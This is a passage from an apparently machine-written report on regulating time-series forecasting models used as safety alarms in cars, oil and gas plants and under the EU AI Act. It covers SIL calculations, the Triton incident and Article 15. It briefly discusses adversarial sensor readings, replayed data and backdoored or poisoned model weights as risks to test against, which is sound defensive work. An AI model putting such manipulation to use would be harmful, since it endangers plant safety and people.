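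For vehicle approval, an assessor could ask for attack results on the manufacturer's own battery data. Replayed readings, frozen values and slow drifts matter as much as gradient attacks. The tester should know the model and the cross-checks. The test report should give the share of failing cells that the monitor still detects under attack, the detection delay and the false-alarm rate, with separate figures for hot weather, cold weather and old batteries. The assessor could also ask where the model's weights came from and check their digital fingerprint.

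Manufacturers would have to produce most of this evidence themselves, since the published attacks on vehicle networks used only small detectors.

### Does replacing the model reopen approval?

Replacing the model does not automatically reopen approval. The answer depends on where the model runs and what relies on it.

Regulation 156 defines software as the digital data and instructions in a vehicle's electronic control system. Model weights stored in the car fit that definition, so new weights are a software update even if the code doesn't change. The manufacturer must assess whether the update affects an approved system, changes a function, or invalidates earlier test results. If the vehicle's approved performance or documentation changes, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority, which can accept the change or require a new test report.

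| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| New cloud model, advice only | Outside Regulation 156 if nothing in the car changes; review the risk assessment under Regulation 155 |
| New model in the car, advice only | Recorded software update; probably no new approval |
| New model that controls a required battery warning | Notify the authority; new tests and an extended approval are likely |
| New model that feeds an automated driving system | Revise the safety case; the authority would probably want to review it |

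Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification to the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance or the required documents. This may apply to replacing a cloud model, which is easy to overlook because the manufacturer can do it without sending anything to the car. For example, replacing TimesFM 2.5 with Chronos-2 would mean that one falsified sensor could affect the forecasts for other sensors. The risk assessment would need to reflect that, and the authority could reasonably expect to be notified.

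Attacks transfer poorly between foundation models, so results from the old model would be weak evidence of how well the new one resists attack. A manufacturer should repeat the attack tests each time it replaces the model, even if accuracy on ordinary data has improved.

The rules for software updates are changing. Amendments to UN Regulation 156 became binding on June 4, 2026 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156*, 2026). Experts have since discussed when an update to cars already on the road needs a new software identification number (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). A proposal would let manufacturers get separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations*, 2026). A carmaker could then keep a tested time-series model in its older cars while it seeks approval for a different one in new cars.

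## What would oil and gas operators and regulators require?

Oil and gas regulators mostly leave operators to show that their plants are safe, and no authority has to approve a forecasting model before a company installs it. An operator could use a time-series foundation model today for maintenance advice or an extra alarm, provided the plant's safety calculations still hold if the model fails. A model responsible for shutting the plant down by itself would need to meet functional-safety standards, and there is no established way to apply those to a network with 120 million weights.

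In the UK, a company that runs an offshore platform must write a safety case, which identifies the major hazards and explains how the company controls them. The regulator must accept it before the platform starts work. The UK introduced this system after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in the North Sea. Independent specialists must verify the equipment that prevents major accidents, but the regulator does not certify each sensor or program. In the United States, process-safety rules require onshore plants to analyse their hazards and show that their equipment follows good engineering practice. Engineers in both countries mainly use industry standards to decide what good practice is.

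### The attack on a safety system

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers, made by Schneider Electric, are meant to shut the process down in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the office and control networks to the safety system, and the malware gave them complete remote control of it. If the plant had then entered a dangerous state, they could have prevented the shutdown.

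Bugs in the malware spoiled the attack. Several controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down, and the investigation uncovered the intruders. The intruders later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute. SecurityWeek reported that a US indictment accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute of causing two emergency shutdowns.

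The plant had separate safety controllers, but the attackers could reach them over a network. The FBI advises operators to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers away, and use a one-way gateway for any application that needs their data. A forecasting model could receive pressure readings through such a gateway, but an intruder on the model's server could not use that link to send commands back to the controllers.

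### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main functional-safety standards. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronic systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to a complete safety function, from the pressure sensor to the valve that closes, based on how often the function fails when needed.

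The table gives the bands for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column shows how many demands in a row would have to succeed for a tester to be 95% confident that the function meets the band's upper limit.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 29 |
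| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | About 30,000 |

These are probabilities per demand, unlike aviation's limits per flight hour. If a hazard arises once in ten years, one plant would need 290 years to have even 29 real demands. An operator would therefore have to test a model on simulated or recorded events, but public oil-well data contain only a handful of real examples of the rarest events.

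One weak part can determine the rating of the whole function. Suppose a pressure shutdown has a transmitter that fails on 0.2% of demands, a logic unit that fails on 0.01% and a valve that fails on 0.6%. The shutdown then fails on about 0.8% of demands, which is SIL 2. Engineers then add a model that blocks the shutdown when it classifies the pressure reading as false. If the model wrongly classifies 3% of dangerous pressure rises as false readings, the function fails on about 3.8% of demands and drops to SIL 1.

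In addition to the bands, the standards require stricter development methods at each higher level, as in aviation. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and it has no method for assessing a large neural network.

Under IEC 61511, an operator can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for an alarm outside the safety system, so the risk calculation has to assume that the alarm fails at least one time in ten. That failure rate includes failures by the people who respond to the alarm. If a model detects 95% of dangerous events and the control-room staff respond correctly to 95% of its alarms, the combination works 90.25% of the time, just above the 90% needed to claim the full tenfold reduction.

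### When one attacker causes the event and blinds the alarm

Suppose dangerous overpressure begins 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and a model-driven alarm fails one time in ten. If the two are independent, the rate of overpressure that nobody stops is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year,

or once a century. But an attacker who can raise the pressure may also be able to replay healthy readings to the model. If the same attacker starts the event and blinds the alarm, the alarm fails every time, and the rate stays at 0.1 a year.

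The rate for a mixture of accidents and attacks falls in between. If attackers cause a tenth of the events and blind the alarm each time, the remaining rate is 0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.019 a year, nearly twice the original estimate. Nobody can measure the attackers' share in advance, because attackers decide when to act.

A frozen transmitter that feeds both the controller and the model can do the same without an attacker. An operator claiming the tenfold reduction therefore has to show that the alarm shares no sensor, network or password with whatever could start the event.

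The claim affects how reliable the shutdown system has to be. Suppose the company accepts no more than one disaster in 10,000 years from this hazard, or 0.0001 a year. Without the alarm, the shutdown system must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which calls for SIL 3. With the alarm, the limit is once in 100, so SIL 2 is enough. If the company installs the SIL 2 system and an attacker then blinds the alarm, the rate could be as high as 0.001 a year, ten times what the company accepts. If the attacker also disables the shutdown system, as Triton could have done, the rate returns to 0.1 a year.

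A sensible operator would claim no risk reduction from a model-driven alarm and would design the shutdown as if the alarm did not exist, even though the alarm can prevent accidents. A spring-loaded relief valve is a good last protection because it opens at a set pressure without software or a network.

### Security standards and pipeline rules

IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. Engineers usually take the details from IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, the operator divides the plant into zones with similar security needs and controls every connection between them. Each zone gets a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental or casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with large resources). An operator cannot convert security level 3 into SIL 3, because security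 levels are not probabilities.

A model fits into this scheme fairly easily. The operator could put it in a monitoring zone that receives copies of sensor readings but has no route to the safety controllers. This would limit the damage from a backdoor in downloaded weights, but it would not help if someone falsified the readings before they left the control zone. IEC 62443 also sets no test for how far falsified readings may move a forecast.

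American pipeline rules have a similar gap. Federal rules require leak detection on most pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids. Operators who detect leaks with software must follow API RP 1130, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute. The simplest software compares the flow into a pipeline with the flow out. If 1,000 m³ an hour goes in and the alarm is set to a 1% difference, a leak of just under 10 m³ an hour, or nearly 240 m³ a day, raises no alarm.

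A foundation model might detect smaller leaks by forecasting the normal difference between the two flows. But it could miss a slowly growing leak, just as it could miss slow sensor drift, so the operator should also keep the fixed limit.

The Transportation Security Administration oversees pipeline security. After a ransomware attack stopped the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the agency ordered the operators of critical pipelines to separate their office and control networks, restrict access and monitor for intrusions. It proposed permanent regulations in November 2024. These measures make it harder to falsify the readings that any model receives.

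### Guidance written for AI

The newer documents on industrial AI are mostly advice. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. An operator that wants to use a foundation model for control would do best to protect the equipment with a conventional safety function, because its engineers already know how to assess a pressure switch and a valve.

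A successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part, which covers them, in May 2024. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on April 11, 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says the series will cover in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That is useful in oil and gas, where safety and security engineers have often worked from separate standards.

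DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, published the recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, in 2023. It describes a framework for building evidence that a particular AI system will meet expectations, and it binds a company only if a contract or the company's own rules adopt it. DNV's normal certificates last three to five years, but DNV explains that each new piece of data could invalidate a certificate for an AI system. In 2026, DNV repeated that assurance has to continue while the system is in use.

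This argument is strongest for models that keep learning. A zero-shot model's weights are fixed, so a certificate for them would remain valid as new readings arrive, but the detector may still fail when the crude oil changes from one year to the next.

The most direct security advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in seven countries including the United States. This voluntary guidance covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment. It advises operators to understand the technology, decide whether a task needs it, test and govern it, keep human oversight, and ensure that the system can fail safely. It lists model drift over time and bypassed safety processes among the main risks.

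None of these documents gives a pass mark for robustness, so an operator would have to set its own, based on attack tests with data from its plant.

### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is legally binding, but its main technical requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. A time-series model could fall into that group as a safety component of either critical infrastructure (Annex III) or a regulated product (Annex I).

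The critical-infrastructure list covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not oil. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret gas supply broadly, from production and processing to storage and pipelines, but exclude oil production, refining, storage and pipelines. They also limit the category to companies that a member state has designated as critical. The same alarm model could therefore be high-risk at a gas terminal but not at a neighbouring oil terminal. The draft does not explain how the rules apply to a platform that produces both.

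The model must also protect people or property directly. The Commission's only gas example is a tool that predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance, which is not a safety component because the existing safety systems keep working independently. But the draft also counts a system as a safety component if it detects the need for maintenance and skipping that maintenance could directly cause harm. The electricity examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page are harder to reconcile. Anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, while anomaly detection that warns control-room staff of an outage is not.

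Whether anyone relies on the model probably matters most. A gas company that claims a tenfold risk reduction for an alarm could hardly argue that the alarm has no safety function. The argument is much stronger if the company claims no risk reduction for the alarm and has an independent shutdown system. A detector that looks only for cyberattacks would also fall outside the high-risk requirements, so a gas company could probably use TimesFM to look for replayed readings without meeting them.

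The guidelines may still change. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The draft also predates *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July and changed the definition of a safety component. Systems used only for convenience or better performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

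Oil companies still have to check the product rules, which cover products including pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In both oil and gas plants, a model built into such equipment is high-risk if it is a safety component and the equipment needs an outside assessment. The same test applied to machinery, which includes many pumps and compressors, until the European Union moved machinery to separate rules in July.

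### What Article 15 asks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must withstand errors and faults, and their developers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Developers must also state each system's accuracy in its instructions.

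The law requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no numerical limits, so a gas company could not look up how much an attack is allowed to change a forecast. It also doesn't prescribe a defence. Backup systems and fail-safe plans can count towards robustness, which helps a plant that has an independent shutdown system.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes caused by an attacker from those that arise naturally, such as distribution shift. Article 15 of the Act covers natural errors and faults mainly under robustness, and attacks under cybersecurity. A gas company would need to test for both.

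European standards should eventually give more detail. CEN's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, including weaknesses specific to AI. Public comments closed on July 14, 2026.

A gas company that downloads a general forecaster and uses it as a safety alarm would generally become the provider under the Act, responsible for meeting Article 15. The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to provide the information a high-risk provider needs, but it exempts those who publish open-source components, unless the components are general-purpose AI models. A forecaster such as Chronos-2 probably isn't one. If so, the company would have to deal with the risk of poisoned pretraining data with little help from the model's developer.

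For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment itself and keeps the documents for the authorities, much as an operator does with its safety calculations. No outside body would normally check the result before use.

### Aircraft, vehicles and the new dates

Aircraft and road vehicles are in a separate part of Annex I, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and the Act contains a similar instruction for vehicles. The July amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the extension as a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities in charge. The road-traffic entry in Annex III covers systems that manage traffic, such as signals, but not a car's own sensors.

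The amendment also delayed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. The table shows how they would probably apply to models in the three sectors.

| Use of the model | Position under the Act | Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Engine control in an aircraft | Aviation rules | Not directly |
| Battery protection in a car | Vehicle approval rules | Not directly |
| Maintenance advice on the ground for an airline | Not on the critical-infrastructure list | No |
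| Alarm that a critical gas company relies on for safety | High-risk (Annex III) | From December 2, 2027 |
| Maintenance advice for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | Outside, according to the draft guidelines | No |
| Alarm at an oil refinery, separate from any regulated product | Oil is excluded | No |
| Safety component of pressure or explosive-atmosphere equipment that needs outside assessment | High-risk (Annex I) | From August 2, 2028 |

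If a private gas company puts an alarm model into service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk requirements apply only once the company makes a significant change to the design. Recalculating the alarm limits would probably not count as a significant change, but replacing TimesFM 2.5 with Chronos-2 probably would. The company would then have a reason to keep the older model even if tests showed that the newer one was harder to attack.
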